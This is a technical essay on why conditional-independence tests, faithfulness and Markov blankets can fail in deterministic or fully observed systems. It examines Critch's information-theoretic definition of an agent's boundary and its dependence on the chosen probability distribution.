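# Why conditional independence fails in deterministic and fully observed systems

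## Graphs, conditional independence and the boundary of an agent

A causal graph is a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow represents a direct causal influence of one variable on another. Since the 1980s, statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have studied how much of such a graph they can infer from data alone. They rely mainly on conditional independence, where two variables that carry information about each other stop doing so once a third is known.

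Conditional independence has a second use. If some set of variables screens off the inside of a cell or a computer program from everything outside it, that set looks like a boundary, and several researchers have proposed defining the boundary of an agent this way. Both uses need some uncertainty for the probabilities to describe. They also need faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the graph. Systems that follow exact rules, systems whose complete state an observer already knows, and systems that regulate themselves or have come to rest can lack uncertainty or violate faithfulness.

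Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, want a formal boundary because many of their problems seem to presuppose one. Andrew Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, lists eight problems that he believes would benefit from a better account of where a living system ends. AI boxing, or containment, means confining an AI system so that it affects the world only through restricted output channels. Corrigibility means building a mind that cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Mild optimisation aims for systems that optimise no more than they have to, and impact regularisation aims for systems that cause few side effects. A mesa-optimiser is a learned model that is itself an optimiser, so finding one requires recognising something like an agent inside a larger system. The other three problems are counterfactuals in decision theory (what would have happened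 had the AI system chosen differently), changes in human preferences over time, and the conflict between consequentialist reasoning and both containment and corrigibility. Critch also ties boundaries to respect for human autonomy, people's ability to make their own decisions, and speculates that very different parties could agree on a boundary if its definition used only information and causation. His own definition uses conditional mutual information to measure leaks across the boundary.

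### Conditional independence in numbers

Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, for someone who knows Z, learning Y does not change the probabilities for X. In a crude model of a cell, a nutrient E is present outside the cell half of the time. A receptor B in the membrane registers E correctly nine times in ten, and the cell's internal state V matches the receptor nine times in ten. An observer who learns that the nutrient is present should raise the probability that V is "on" from 0.5 to 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 for two correct steps, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for two errors that cancel). For an observer who already knows that the receptor is on, the probability that V is on is 0.9, and learning whether the nutrient is present does not change it. So V and E are dependent, but they are conditionally independent given B.

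Conditional mutual information measures how much dependence is left over, in bits:

I(X;Y|Z) = Σ p(x,y,z) log₂ [ p(x,y|z) / ( p(x|z) p(y|z) ) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of values and is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z. Leaving out Z gives ordinary mutual information. In the cell, E gives an observer 0.32 bits about V if the observer has not seen the receptor, and none otherwise. If the membrane leaks, so that V matches the receptor only six times in ten when receptor and nutrient disagree, I(V;E|B) rises to about 0.04 bits. The leak has a large effect when the two disagree, but they do so only one time in ten, so a test on a few dozen cells would usually miss it.

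### Causal graphs and the Markov condition

A causal graph has no cycles: following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. A variable's direct causes are its parents, the variables it directly affects are its children, and everything downstream is a descendant. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, describe the equations that usually stand behind such a graph. Each variable has an assignment

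Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ are its parents, fᵢ is its mechanism and Uᵢ is a noise term covering whatever the model leaves out. The functions are deterministic, so all the randomness enters through the noise.

If the noise terms are independent of one another, the distribution satisfies the Markov condition, under which each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents (Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, *Causation, Prediction, and Search*). Equivalently, the joint probability is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. For the cell, whose graph is E → B → V, that product is p(E) p(B|E) p(V|B).

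Judea Pearl, who developed much of this theory, regards macroscopic systems as deterministic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, he thinks modellers never have access to every relevant cause, but the Markov condition holds once they have included enough causes that the omitted ones are independent of each other. On this view, the probabilities in a causal graph describe the modeller's ignorance, and a complete enough description of the system would remove them.

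The rule for reading independences from a graph is d-separation. It applies to each path between two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and whether a path is blocked depends on how the arrows meet at each intermediate variable. In a chain (E → B → V) or a fork (E ← B → V), the two ends are dependent until the observer conditions on the middle variable, which blocks the path. In a collider (X → Y ← Z), the path is initially blocked, and conditioning on Y or any descendant of Y opens it. For example, suppose two independent faults each occur half of the time and a warning lamp lights when at least one is present. When the lamp is lit, each fault has probability 2/3. Finding the second fault returns the probability of the first to 1/2, while ruling out the second raises it to 1.

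A set of variables d-separates X from Y when it blocks every path between them. It blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork variable that is in the set, or a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants is in the set. Under the Markov condition, if a set d-separates X from Y in the graph, then X and Y are conditionally independent given that set in the distribution.

Chains and forks with the same middle variable imply the same independences, so independence tests cannot distinguish them. This limits the use of such tests for finding a boundary, because the receptor in the cell would pass the same test if the arrows ran from the inside out.

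### Faithfulness and the measure-zero defence

The Markov condition lets us infer conditional independences in the data from d-separations in the graph. Inferring a graph from data requires the converse, faithfulness, which holds when every conditional independence in the distribution corresponds to a d-separation in the graph. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) summarizes faithfulness as "no causation without correlation".

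It can fail. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen work through a linear example in which X₁ affects X₃ both directly and by way of X₂:

X₁ := U₁,  X₂ := αX₁ + U₂,  X₃ := βX₁ + γX₂ + U₃

Substituting the second equation into the third gives X₃ = (β + αγ)X₁ + γU₂ + U₃. If β = −αγ (for instance, α = 2, γ = 3 and β = −6), the direct and indirect effects cancel. X₁ and X₃ are then independent even though two causal routes connect them, and an algorithm that assumes faithfulness will remove the arrow between them.

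The usual defence is that such a coincidence has probability zero. In the example, the cancelling values form a surface, β + αγ = 0, in the three-dimensional space of coefficients, and a surface has no volume. *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (Meek 2013, first published in 1995) extended the result from linear Gaussian models to discrete ones. Each independence that the graph does not imply holds only where some polynomial in the parameters equals zero. The solutions of a non-trivial polynomial equation have measure zero (measure generalises length, area and volume), and a graph has only finitely many such independences, so the unfaithful parameters together also have measure zero. Meek interprets this to mean that parameters drawn at random from a smooth distribution have probability zero of being unfaithful.

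That reading assumes that a system's parameters are drawn from a smooth distribution, but nobody draws the parameters of a real system that way. *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences* (Weinberger, 2017) takes the precise condition from the philosopher Daniel Steel, who requires each parameter to vary continuously, both by itself and given the values of any of the others. A process that sets one parameter in response to another breaks this condition. In Steel's example, a city improves its roads, which leads people to drive faster, and then hires just enough police to keep traffic deaths where they were.

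Natural selection may do the same without any planner. Andersen, in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, points out that the rational numbers also have measure zero among the reals, yet people encounter them constantly because they don't draw numbers at random. Organisms whose mechanisms balance closely enough to keep their internal state steady are the ones that survive, so balanced parameter values should be common among the systems biologists study.

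Weinberger replies to the planner case that it makes sense to assign a probability to a parameter only if the parameter depends on some further variable. Here that variable is the city's decision, a common cause of the road works and the policing. Adding the decision to the model restores faithfulness, provided that it sometimes takes values at which the two effects do not cancel. This seems right, but it helps only an analyst who can identify the coordinating variable and observe it varying, and a regulator that always makes the effects cancel provides no such variation.

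Near-cancellation causes trouble even without exact cancellation. Meek suggested that the interesting problems in learning from samples involve near violations, which do not have measure zero. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) cites work showing that apparent violations occur surprisingly often in finite samples. One response is to assume that every dependence the graph allows exceeds some threshold. However, Zhang and Spirtes note in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) that lowering the threshold may not make the excluded region arbitrarily small unless the parameters have bounded ranges.

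Boeken, Forré and Mooij gave the most general version of the defence in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024). They proved that among all distributions satisfying the Markov condition for a given graph, the faithful ones form an open and dense set. An arbitrarily small change can therefore make any unfaithful distribution faithful, and a faithful distribution stays faithful under all sufficiently small changes. For the restricted families of models that statisticians use in practice, however, their theorems require at least one faithful member in the family. A family in which one variable always copies another may contain only unfaithful members.

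### Markov blankets and cuts of the graph

In a causal graph, the Markov blanket of a variable consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Given the blanket, the variable is independent of everything else in the graph. Each child is a collider, so conditioning on it makes its parents informative about one another. The blanket therefore has to include the children's other parents to block that path. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues show a network of twenty variables in which one variable has a blanket of six, consisting of two parents, two children and those children's two other parents. The blanket of a group of variables, such as those inside a cell, consists of their parents, children and children's other parents that lie outside the group.

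There are two ways to apply this idea to an agent, and they can give different answers. One is to look for a cut of the graph, a set of variables that blocks every path between inside and outside. Whether a set is a cut depends on the system's mechanisms. The other is to look for a statistical blanket, a set of variables given which inside and outside are independent in the distribution at hand. By the Markov condition, every cut is also a statistical blanket. The converse requires faithfulness. In the cancelling example, let X₁ be the environment and X₃ the agent's interior. The two are independent without conditioning on anything, so the empty set passes the statistical test, even though X₁ acts directly on X₃ and no cut exists. Adding X₂ to the proposed blanket makes it fail the statistical test, because X₁ and X₃ are dependent given X₂.

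Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a property of models, useful for simplifying calculations. In work on the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of self-organising systems, the blanket became a physical boundary between an organism and its world. Bruineberg and colleagues call the first kind "Pearl blankets" and the second "Friston blankets", and argue that moving from the first to the second requires premises that the mathematics does not supply. A modeller who changes the variables or redraws the graph changes the blanket without changing the organism.

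### Observing and intervening

Observing a variable's value is different from setting it. An observer who sees that the cell's internal state is on should raise the probability of nutrient outside from 0.5 to 0.82. An experimenter who switches the internal state on learns nothing about the nutrient, so the probability stays at 0.5. Pearl writes this intervention as do(V = on), where V is the internal state. It replaces the mechanism for V with a constant, which removes the arrows into V and leaves every other mechanism unchanged.

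Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give an example with invented data on two genes that correlate equally strongly with a trait. Knocking out gene A reduces the trait because gene A causes it, but knocking out gene B does not affect the trait because gene B only shares a common cause with it. No analysis of the correlations alone could tell the two genes apart.

The right intervention can also expose a cancellation. In the linear example, changing X₁ alone has no effect on X₃, because the two routes still offset each other. Holding X₂ fixed while changing X₁ blocks the indirect route, so X₃ changes by the full direct effect.

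### Dynamical systems and four conditions to keep apart

Systems that change over time, such as cells, thermostats and computer programs, can be described as dynamical systems. A dynamical system is a set of variables with a rule that takes the present state to the next. In continuous time the rule is often a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x), which over a short step dt amounts to x(t + dt) = x(t) + dt · f(x(t)). We can read the causal structure from which variables appear in each variable's update. A causal graph can represent feedback without cycles if each variable has a separate node at each moment. For example, the temperature now affects the heater a little later, and the heater then affects the temperature later still.

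Nothing in the equation is random. Probabilities enter when noise drives the system, when an analyst averages over time, or when the starting state is uncertain. Four conditions affect how much of that uncertainty remains, and discussions of boundaries often fail to distinguish between them.

| Condition | What it means | What can still be uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fully observed | The analyst measures every variable, so no hidden common cause is at work | The values themselves, before anyone looks at them |
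| All values known | The analyst conditions on the complete state | Nothing about that state; all conditional mutual information within it is zero |
| Deterministic dynamics | The present state fixes the next one exactly | The starting state, and with it everything that follows |
| Settled | The variables have stopped changing (resting equilibrium), or only their probability distribution has (steady state) | Differences between one run and another; in a steady state, continuing fluctuations as well |

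A noiseless computer simulation that starts from a random state is deterministic, and a complete log makes it fully observed. Someone who has not read the log still has a distribution over possible states, and can meaningfully ask which variables are independent under that distribution. Reading the log narrows the distribution to a single state but does not change the program's mechanisms. Whether a system has settled is separate from whether it is deterministic or fully observed. A room at constant temperature has settled in one respect even if nobody has measured the heater, and the air in a sealed box can reach a steady state while its molecules keep moving.

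## Choosing a probability distribution when the whole state is known

Suppose an analyst has the complete log of a noiseless simulation and conditions on everything in it. Each variable then takes its logged value with probability 1. For any two variables X and Y, the joint probability of their logged values is 1, and the product of their separate probabilities is also 1, so X and Y are independent. Every set of variables therefore counts as a Markov blanket, including the empty set and a random selection of grid cells.

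Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that in Shannon's theory, information comes only from distributions, and an object that is not random contains none. A useful blanket test therefore needs a distribution that leaves something uncertain. In a closed deterministic system, the starting state fixes the whole trajectory, so the uncertainty has to come from there. Trajectories may merge but never split, so uncertainty about the whole state never grows. An analyst undecided between eight starting states has at most 3 bits of uncertainty about any later state, and so cannot measure a leak of more than 3 bits at any step, whatever the system's mechanisms and however porous the boundary.

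### Critch's definition of a boundary

Critch's definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* explicitly includes the distribution. He represents the world as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends on the past only through the present state W. W is the complete, uncompressed state of the world. A transition function and an initial distribution give a distribution φ over whole trajectories.

He then divides W into four parts. The viscera V are the inside of the system, and E is its environment. The boundary between them has an active part A, controlled mainly by the viscera, and a passive part P, controlled mainly by the environment. In a cell, A might include the pumps that expel waste, and P the receptors. The four parts must together determine W without counting anything twice, but they need not occupy separate regions of space.

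Two quantities measure how well the boundary separates inside from outside. With a prime for the next time step, they are:

Infiltration = Agg I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = Agg I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

Infiltration is the information that the environment gives about the system's next state once the system's present state, including its boundary, is known. Exfiltration is the same quantity in the other direction. "Agg" stands for a way of combining the time steps, such as an average or a maximum. If both quantities are zero, all influence passes inward through P and outward through A. Critch calls a boundary that comes close to this an "approximate directed Markov blanket".

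The separation matters to Critch because he wants to describe the system as making decisions. A decision rule, in his sense, gives probabilities for V′ and A′ using only V, A and P. It leaves out E, so it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. We can measure a rule's error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of the two options Critch suggests, which counts the extra bits of surprise from predicting with the rule instead of the true mechanism. Under this measure, the best possible rule is the conditional distribution p(V′, A′ | V, A, P), and its average error at each step equals the infiltration at that step. Similarly, a "situation rule" predicts P′ and E′ without using V, and its smallest possible error is the exfiltration.

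The last part of the definition requires the viscera and boundary to implement a decision process that keeps the whole arrangement going, so that the same rule still describes the system later. Critch does not require the decisions to be good. A system that reliably follows a poor rule has a low description error as long as following the rule does not destroy it.

### What infiltration measures under deterministic dynamics

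The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty that remains once Z is known. Any conditional mutual information is a difference between two such entropies. *Response and flux of information in extended non-equilibrium dynamics* (2021) uses this identity for transfer entropy, a close relative of infiltration that measures how much one variable's past helps to predict another beyond what the second variable's own past provides. For infiltration at a single step, the identity gives

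I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P) = H(V′, A′ | V, A, P) − H(V′, A′ | V, A, P, E)

V, A, P and E make up the complete state. If the dynamics are deterministic, the complete state fixes V′ and A′, so the last term is zero and

infiltration = H(V′, A′ | V, A, P)

By the same steps, exfiltration equals H(P′, E′ | A, P, E). In a noisy system, the second term would subtract the noise. Here there is no noise, so infiltration is all the uncertainty about the system's next state that remains once its present state is known. That amount depends on the distribution the analyst chose.

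For example, suppose every part of the state is a single bit. The next internal state is V′ = P XOR E, which is 1 when P and E differ and 0 when they match, and V alone determines A′. An observer who knows V, A and P can be unsure only about E, so infiltration equals H(E | V, A, P).

| Distribution | Infiltration | Best decision rule for V′ | Effect of flipping E alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| E is a fair coin, independent of V, A and P | 1 bit | Either value, with probability 0.5 | V′ flips |
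| E is 1 with probability 0.9, independent of V, A and P | 0.469 bits | The opposite of P, with probability 0.9 | V′ flips |
| E always equals P | 0 | Always 0 | V′ flips |
| Only one trajectory is possible | 0 | The value on that trajectory | V′ flips |

The mechanism leaks equally in all four cases. But under the last two distributions, the system's boundary appears to block all inward influence, and the rule "V′ is always 0" holds until something makes E differ from P.

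A cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by the same local rule, provides a less contrived example. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) studies the one-dimensional automaton rule 54, in which small moving patterns called gliders travel across a repeating background. In the background, each cell's past almost completely predicts its next state, so a neighbour adds almost no information and transfer entropy nearly vanishes. Each cell still depends on its neighbours there, and the measured causal effect was about as strong as in the gliders. Averaged over the whole automaton, transfer entropy from a cell's left-hand neighbour was 0.193 bits, even after conditioning on the other neighbour, while the interventional measure gave 0.523 bits. Part of the gap arises because an average over observations leaves out combinations of states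 that never occur.

In a deterministic system with finitely many states, infiltration at one step is zero exactly when, for each possible value of (V, A, P), every environment that can occur with it leads to the same V′ and A′. If the distribution gives nonzero probability to every combination of V, A, P and E, a zero therefore means that E has no direct effect on the system. Switching between such distributions can change the size of a leak, but not whether there is one. The first two distributions in the table come close enough to covering every combination to reveal the leak, because both values of E can occur with each value of P.

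Infiltration can never exceed H(E | V, A, P), so an analyst should report that ceiling alongside it. If infiltration is 0.01 bits and the ceiling is 5 bits, the environment varied a lot and the system hardly responded. If the ceiling is also 0.01 bits, the environment hardly varied, and the analyst can't infer anything about the boundary from the low infiltration.

The bits in a measured leak should not be attributed to the environment alone. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, analysed two time series in which X is a fresh fair coin flip each time and Y's next value is the XOR of the current values of X and Y. Transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, even though neither X nor Y alone gives any information about Y's next value. An analyst who conditions on X first would attribute the same bit to Y. Likewise, in the boundary example with a fair coin for both P and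 E, E alone gives no information about V′. Infiltration of 1 bit shows that the environment makes a difference, but it should not be read as a bit of environmental data entering the system.

Computation raises two further problems. First, if the variables are continuous, a deterministic relation can make mutual information infinite, because a real number carries unlimited digits. The analyst then has to round the variables, and the result depends on how finely. Second, the log may contain too little data. An analyst who estimates probabilities from frequencies in a log will find zero conditional entropy whenever each value of (V, A, P) appears only once. Twenty binary variables have about a million joint values, so a log of a few hundred steps may contain almost no repeats, and nearly every proposed boundary will look perfect. Critch's uncompressed variables would make this far worse.

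### The dispute over which distribution to use

Critch's definition takes φ as given, which leaves a lot open. *Lenia* (2018) describes a system that illustrates this, a two-dimensional cellular automaton with continuous space, time and states, in which simulations have produced more than 400 "species" of lifelike patterns. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) describes four of these creatures as self-maintaining moving patterns, each arising from a particular rule and initial condition. Such a creature seems to have a boundary because we imagine it holding together when other things hit it.

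Whether φ reflects this depends on the starting states. Suppose each one contains a single creature in an otherwise empty world, with a random position and direction, and the split into V, A, P and E moves with it. (Gliders in the related Game of Life pose a further problem, since Biehl argues in *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory* that no fixed split of the state captures them.) The analyst could draw the boundary down the middle of the creature. Because only one shape occurs, either half can be inferred from the other. Infiltration and exfiltration are then both zero, so half a creature passes the test. This boundary is accidental, since it passes only because the world is too simple to contain counterexamples.

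A distribution that included projectiles and other creatures would remove this accident. Damage to one half would no longer be visible in the other, so the half-creature would start to leak. But someone has to decide which encounters to include and how often they happen. Giving much weight to starting states tuned so that everything breaks down into noise would seem odd, but the definition doesn't exclude them.

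One proposal is to derive the distribution φ from a causal model of the stable mechanisms in the world. If Lenia contained a gun that fired projectiles in random directions, or scarce sources of food, then φ should give weight to trajectories in which a creature dodges a projectile, because something in the world produces them. On this view, the empty world is too poor a test, and no mechanism would produce the finely tuned decay into noise.

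I think this is right about which situations to include, but it does not settle how much weight each one gets. In a closed deterministic world, the gun's firing directions also depend on the starting state, so "random directions" is itself a choice of distribution. Lenia's basic rule is the same everywhere, so a gun in Lenia would be another pattern that arises only from some starting states. The analyst has to choose those starting states before the gun can help.

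A richer distribution also cannot remove every unwanted boundary. In an automaton whose cells respond only to neighbours within a fixed distance, any patch of the grid can serve as V, with a ring around it as A and a second ring around that as P. If both rings are as thick as that distance, V′ and A′ depend only on V, A and P, while P′ and E′ depend only on A, P and E. Infiltration and exfiltration are therefore zero under every distribution, even if the patch is empty. The rings cut the causal graph, and the automaton's own rule, applied to the patch, is a perfect decision rule at every time step. To exclude such patches, the analyst has to restrict which rules count as decisions, a question Critch leaves open.

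Researchers who study causation and individuality in complex systems have had a similar argument about whether to use observed data. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) look for individuals in measurements taken over time, and count a grouping as legitimate if it carries information from its past into its future. In *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition*, Yang, Pan and Zhang (2025) object that the observed distribution depends on the initial conditions and on how long the system has been running, while a system's capacity to respond to its environment should depend only on its mechanism. They ran ten-cell automata for 200 steps from every initial condition and calculated the mutual information between successive states of one cell. For some rules, the result depended heavily on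 the initial condition. Their measure therefore assumes that someone has set the system and its environment to a uniform distribution, with every joint state equally likely.

Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, compare three choices, which they call intervention distributions because they describe which states an experimenter would set:

| Distribution | How it assigns probabilities | Main weakness |
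|---|---|---|
| Observational | By how often the system visits each state in the long run | Omits what would happen in unvisited states; a system that always comes to rest at a point appears to have no causation |
| Maximum-entropy | Equally to all states | Gives full weight to remote possibilities |
| Local | Equally to states close to the actual one | Needs a measure of closeness |

Comolatti and Hoel's example of a remote possibility involves a houseplant that dies because a friend failed to water it. If every possible intervention is equally likely, the Queen of England's failure to water it was just as much a cause. For their main results, they prefer local distributions, which include only the actual state and those close to it. For the state 001 and a distance of one bit, the states 001, 101, 011 and 000 each get probability 1/4. This excludes remote possibilities such as the Queen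 watering the plant, but closeness depends on how the modeller labelled the states. Comolatti and Hoel acknowledge that a related measure based on flipping bits is sensitive to arbitrary labels.

In their small test model, the three distributions gave qualitatively similar results. We cannot expect this of boundary tests in general, because the XOR mechanism has 1 bit of infiltration under a uniform distribution and none when E always equals P. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) still recommends the uniform distribution, though it acknowledges that critics faulted an earlier version of the theory for depending on it. Using interventional quantities instead of observed ones still requires choosing a distribution. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) defines an interventional version of entropy for which the analyst must specify how often each intervention happens.

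I think the disagreement comes from asking two different questions. A uniform distribution works well for testing whether a mechanism allows any leak at all, because it covers every state. It works much less well for testing whether a boundary holds in the conditions a system actually meets. Most cell membranes would fail in strong acid, and a uniform distribution over chemical environments would include those failures even for cells that never encounter strong acid. In an automaton, a uniform distribution over raw states consists almost entirely of noise. If a fair coin flip sets each cell in a five-by-five patch of the Game of Life, the chance of getting one particular glider with empty cells around it is 1 in 2²⁵, or about 1 in 33 million.

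*A Law of Emergence* (2025) proposes a compromise, which is to fix some large-scale property and make everything else as random as possible. The motivation is the worry that a badly chosen probe might reveal more about the probe than about the system. For example, an analyst could fix the presence of a Lenia creature and randomise its surroundings. This would work well for testing a boundary someone has already proposed, but it could not find the creature, because the analyst must already know what to hold fixed.

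### Can physics or computation supply the distribution?

The world may not have a single correct distribution on which all observers could agree. Classical mechanics suggests a candidate. Its equations preserve volume in the space of possible states (the Liouville measure), so it is natural to treat equal volumes as equally likely. However, Ebtekar and Hutter warn in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023) that states far from equilibrium may have no suitable objective distribution, especially if they result from an intricate computation. Cells and running programs are plausible examples. Invented worlds may not conserve volume at all. In the Game of Life, for example, some states have no predecessor, so a uniform distribution stops being uniform after one step.

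Another approach is to group detailed states into coarse cells (regions in the space of states), since nobody observes the raw state. An analyst who does this can get random-looking behaviour from a deterministic rule. For example, one such rule doubles a number x between 0 and 1 at each step and drops the whole-number part. If we record only whether x is below or above one half, we read its binary digits one at a time. When x is uniformly distributed, these digits behave exactly like fair coin tosses. *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts* (2025) treats systems of this kind and shows that the measure of the cells gives the long-run probabilities for the coarse description.

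The uniform distribution is still an assumption. If x starts at 1/3, its binary digits alternate forever between 0 and 1. The doubling rule is also compatible with a distribution under which each digit is independently 1 with probability 0.9. If these digits drive E in the XOR example, the same deterministic world has infiltration of 0.469 bits under this distribution, compared with 1 bit under the uniform one. Ebtekar and Hutter make a similar assumption when they derive the probabilities for the next coarse cell from a uniform distribution over the present one. Critch's definition requires the world to be a Markov process, and Ebtekar and Hutter add that nobody has yet characterised when a coarse description behaves approximately like one.

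Coarse variables can also hide a leak. If the coarse description of the environment omits the bit E, V′ looks like a spontaneous coin toss inside the system, and measured infiltration falls to zero. They make interventions ambiguous too. Setting x "above one half" does not determine whether the next digit is 0 or 1, which depends on where above one half x lies. *Causal Emergence* (2022) objects that Hoel's method of choosing large-scale variables leaves interventions on them significantly ambiguous in this way.

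Ebtekar and Hutter's own solution is to do without a distribution over states. They adopt an algorithmic entropy due to Peter Gács, which assigns a value to an individual coarse state x:

S(x) = K(x) + log π(x)

K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and π(x) is the volume of the coarse cell. This works well for thermodynamics, but it has two drawbacks for boundaries. First, K depends on the choice of computer. Ebtekar and Hutter show that even a difference of 12 gigabytes is negligible beside the entropy of a macroscopic object, but a far smaller difference would hide a leak of one bit. Second, if a deterministic world has a simple rule and a simple starting state, a short program can produce any later state given the time elapsed, so no part of that state can contain much algorithmic information about another. The starting state now limits the result as the starting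 distribution did before.

Finzi and colleagues instead attribute the uncertainty to the observer's limited computing power. A pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed into a long string of bits, and cryptographers conjecture that some generators produce strings that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from truly random ones without the seed. Suppose such a generator produces E in the XOR example, and V also stores a long record of past outputs. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out the seed from the record and predict the next bit, so infiltration would be at or near zero by Shannon's measure. A realistic observer could do no better than guess and would measure about 1 bit, which is the more useful answer for this mechanism.

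The same idea helps to explain why gliders seem like real objects. Finzi and colleagues note that an observer with unlimited computing power could simulate every cell in the Game of Life, whereas a limited observer would do better to learn the different kinds of objects and how they move. They call their measure of this learnable structure epiplexity, and its value depends on how much computation the observer can do. Epiplexity does not identify which cells belong to which object, so it is not yet a test for boundaries. Limiting the observer's computing power also does not remove the need for a distribution, because the standard definition of a pseudorandom generator assumes a seed chosen uniformly at random.

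## Checking for deterministic relations before reading a graph

Conditional independence tests can fail when some variables are exact functions of others, even if the distribution has plenty of uncertainty. Suppose the cell from the introduction senses a nutrient whose level X takes four equally likely values. The receptor Y is always on at the two higher levels and always off at the two lower ones, and the cell's internal state Z matches the receptor nine times in ten. The true graph is X → Y → Z, where Y = f(X) and only the step from Y to Z is noisy.

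X and Y each provide 0.53 bits of information about Z. X is independent of Z given Y, as the Markov condition requires. Y is also independent of Z given X, because the nutrient level (X) determines the state of the receptor (Y). The graph does not imply this second independence, since it has an arrow from Y to Z.

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is the best-known method for learning a graph from independence tests. It starts with an undirected edge between every pair of variables and tests each pair for independence, first without conditioning on anything, then given one neighbouring variable, then given two, and so on. It deletes the edge between two variables as soon as it finds a conditioning set that makes them independent. It then determines as many arrow directions as it can.

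In the cell, every pair of variables is dependent without conditioning, so the first round keeps all three edges. In the second round, the algorithm deletes X – Z because X and Z are independent given Y, and Y – Z because Y and Z are independent given X. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) uses the same three-variable example to show how PC deletes both edges to Z. An analyst who trusted the result would conclude that neither the nutrient nor the receptor affects the cell's interior, and that the empty set is a good enough boundary.

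The problem is worse in a fully deterministic chain. If X, Y and Z are perfect copies of one another, the PC algorithm deletes two of the three edges, and the order of the tests determines which one remains.

### Why no graph fits

No faithful graph exists here, so a better algorithm could not find one. The separations in any causal graph obey the intersection property. For three variables, this means that if Z is separated from X given Y, and from Y given X, then Z is separated from both without any conditioning.

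To see why, suppose a path from Z to X or Y were open without conditioning on anything. It would contain no colliders. Say the first of the two it reaches from Z is Y. The part from Z to Y does not pass through X, so conditioning on X cannot block it, and Z and Y are not separated given X after all.

In the cell, both independence premises hold, but Z depends on X and Y. Every graph over these three variables therefore violates either the Markov condition or faithfulness. The true graph X → Y → Z does not imply that Y and Z are independent given X. The graph Y ← X → Z does, but it does not imply that X and Z are independent given Y. The two graphs also imply different boundaries, since the receptor carries the nutrient's influence in the first but not in the second.

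Geiger and Pearl (1990) note in *Logical and Algorithmic Properties of Independence and Their Application to Bayesian Networks* that the intersection property holds for every distribution that gives positive probability to all combinations of values, but fails when three variables are identical. A deterministic relation always rules out some combinations. In the cell, for example, the receptor is never off at the highest nutrient level.

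However, positive probabilities do not guarantee faithfulness. In the introduction's linear cancellation example with Gaussian noise, every combination of values is possible, but X₁ is still independent of X₃. This contradicts the claim in *An Efficient Bayesian Network Structure Learning Algorithm*, by Mabrouk, Gonzales and colleagues, that positive probabilities guarantee faithfulness.

### Two levels of description

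Deterministic relations also enter a model whenever it includes both the details of a system and a summary of them. In an example from *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024), X is a list of measurements, Y is their mean, and Z is the mean plus independent noise. The measurements give no further information about Z once the mean is known, and the mean gives none once the measurements are known, because they determine it. Z still depends on both, so the intersection property fails again. Likewise, the kinetic energies of a gas's particles determine its temperature, and an image's pixels determine the position of an object in it. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that causal graphs are the wrong tool for such cases and propose factored space models instead.

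The mean and the receptor need different treatment. The receptor is a separate part of the cell, so an experimenter could switch it on at a low nutrient level and see whether the interior responds. Nobody can change a mean while holding every measurement fixed, so no experiment can show whether Z responds to the mean or to the measurements. An analyst can therefore reasonably leave either the mean or the measurements out of the graph. Leaving out the receptor, however, would remove the boundary the analysis was meant to find.

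### Exclusive-or

A second kind of failure occurs before the analyst conditions on anything. Let A and B be independent fair coin flips and let C = A XOR B. Any two of the three variables are independent, so PC deletes all three edges in its first round, although A and B together determine C. The same relation can involve more variables. If a tenth bit records whether the sum of nine independent fair coin flips is odd, any nine of the ten bits are mutually independent, so a test that leaves out even one bit finds no dependence.

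Unlike the failure in the chain, this one does not need an exact relation. If C is wrong one time in ten, A and C are still independent. The failure does need fair coins, whereas the chain fails whatever the probabilities of the four nutrient levels. But a slightly unfair coin makes A and C only weakly dependent. If B is 1 six times in ten, A gives only 0.03 bits of information about C.

*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* proposes replacing faithfulness with 2-adjacency faithfulness, which makes it possible to detect XOR-type violations and infer part of the graph. These violations are detectable because, when C is the XOR of A and B, A gives a full bit about C once B is known. To find them, the analyst has to test variables in threes, whereas ordinary methods stop after testing pairs.

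### D-separation

Soon after d-separation was introduced, Geiger and Pearl extended it to known graphs with deterministic variables in *On the Logic of Causal Models*. Under their extended rule, which they called ID-separation and which was later renamed D-separation with a capital D, a path is also blocked if the conditioning set functionally determines some variable on it.

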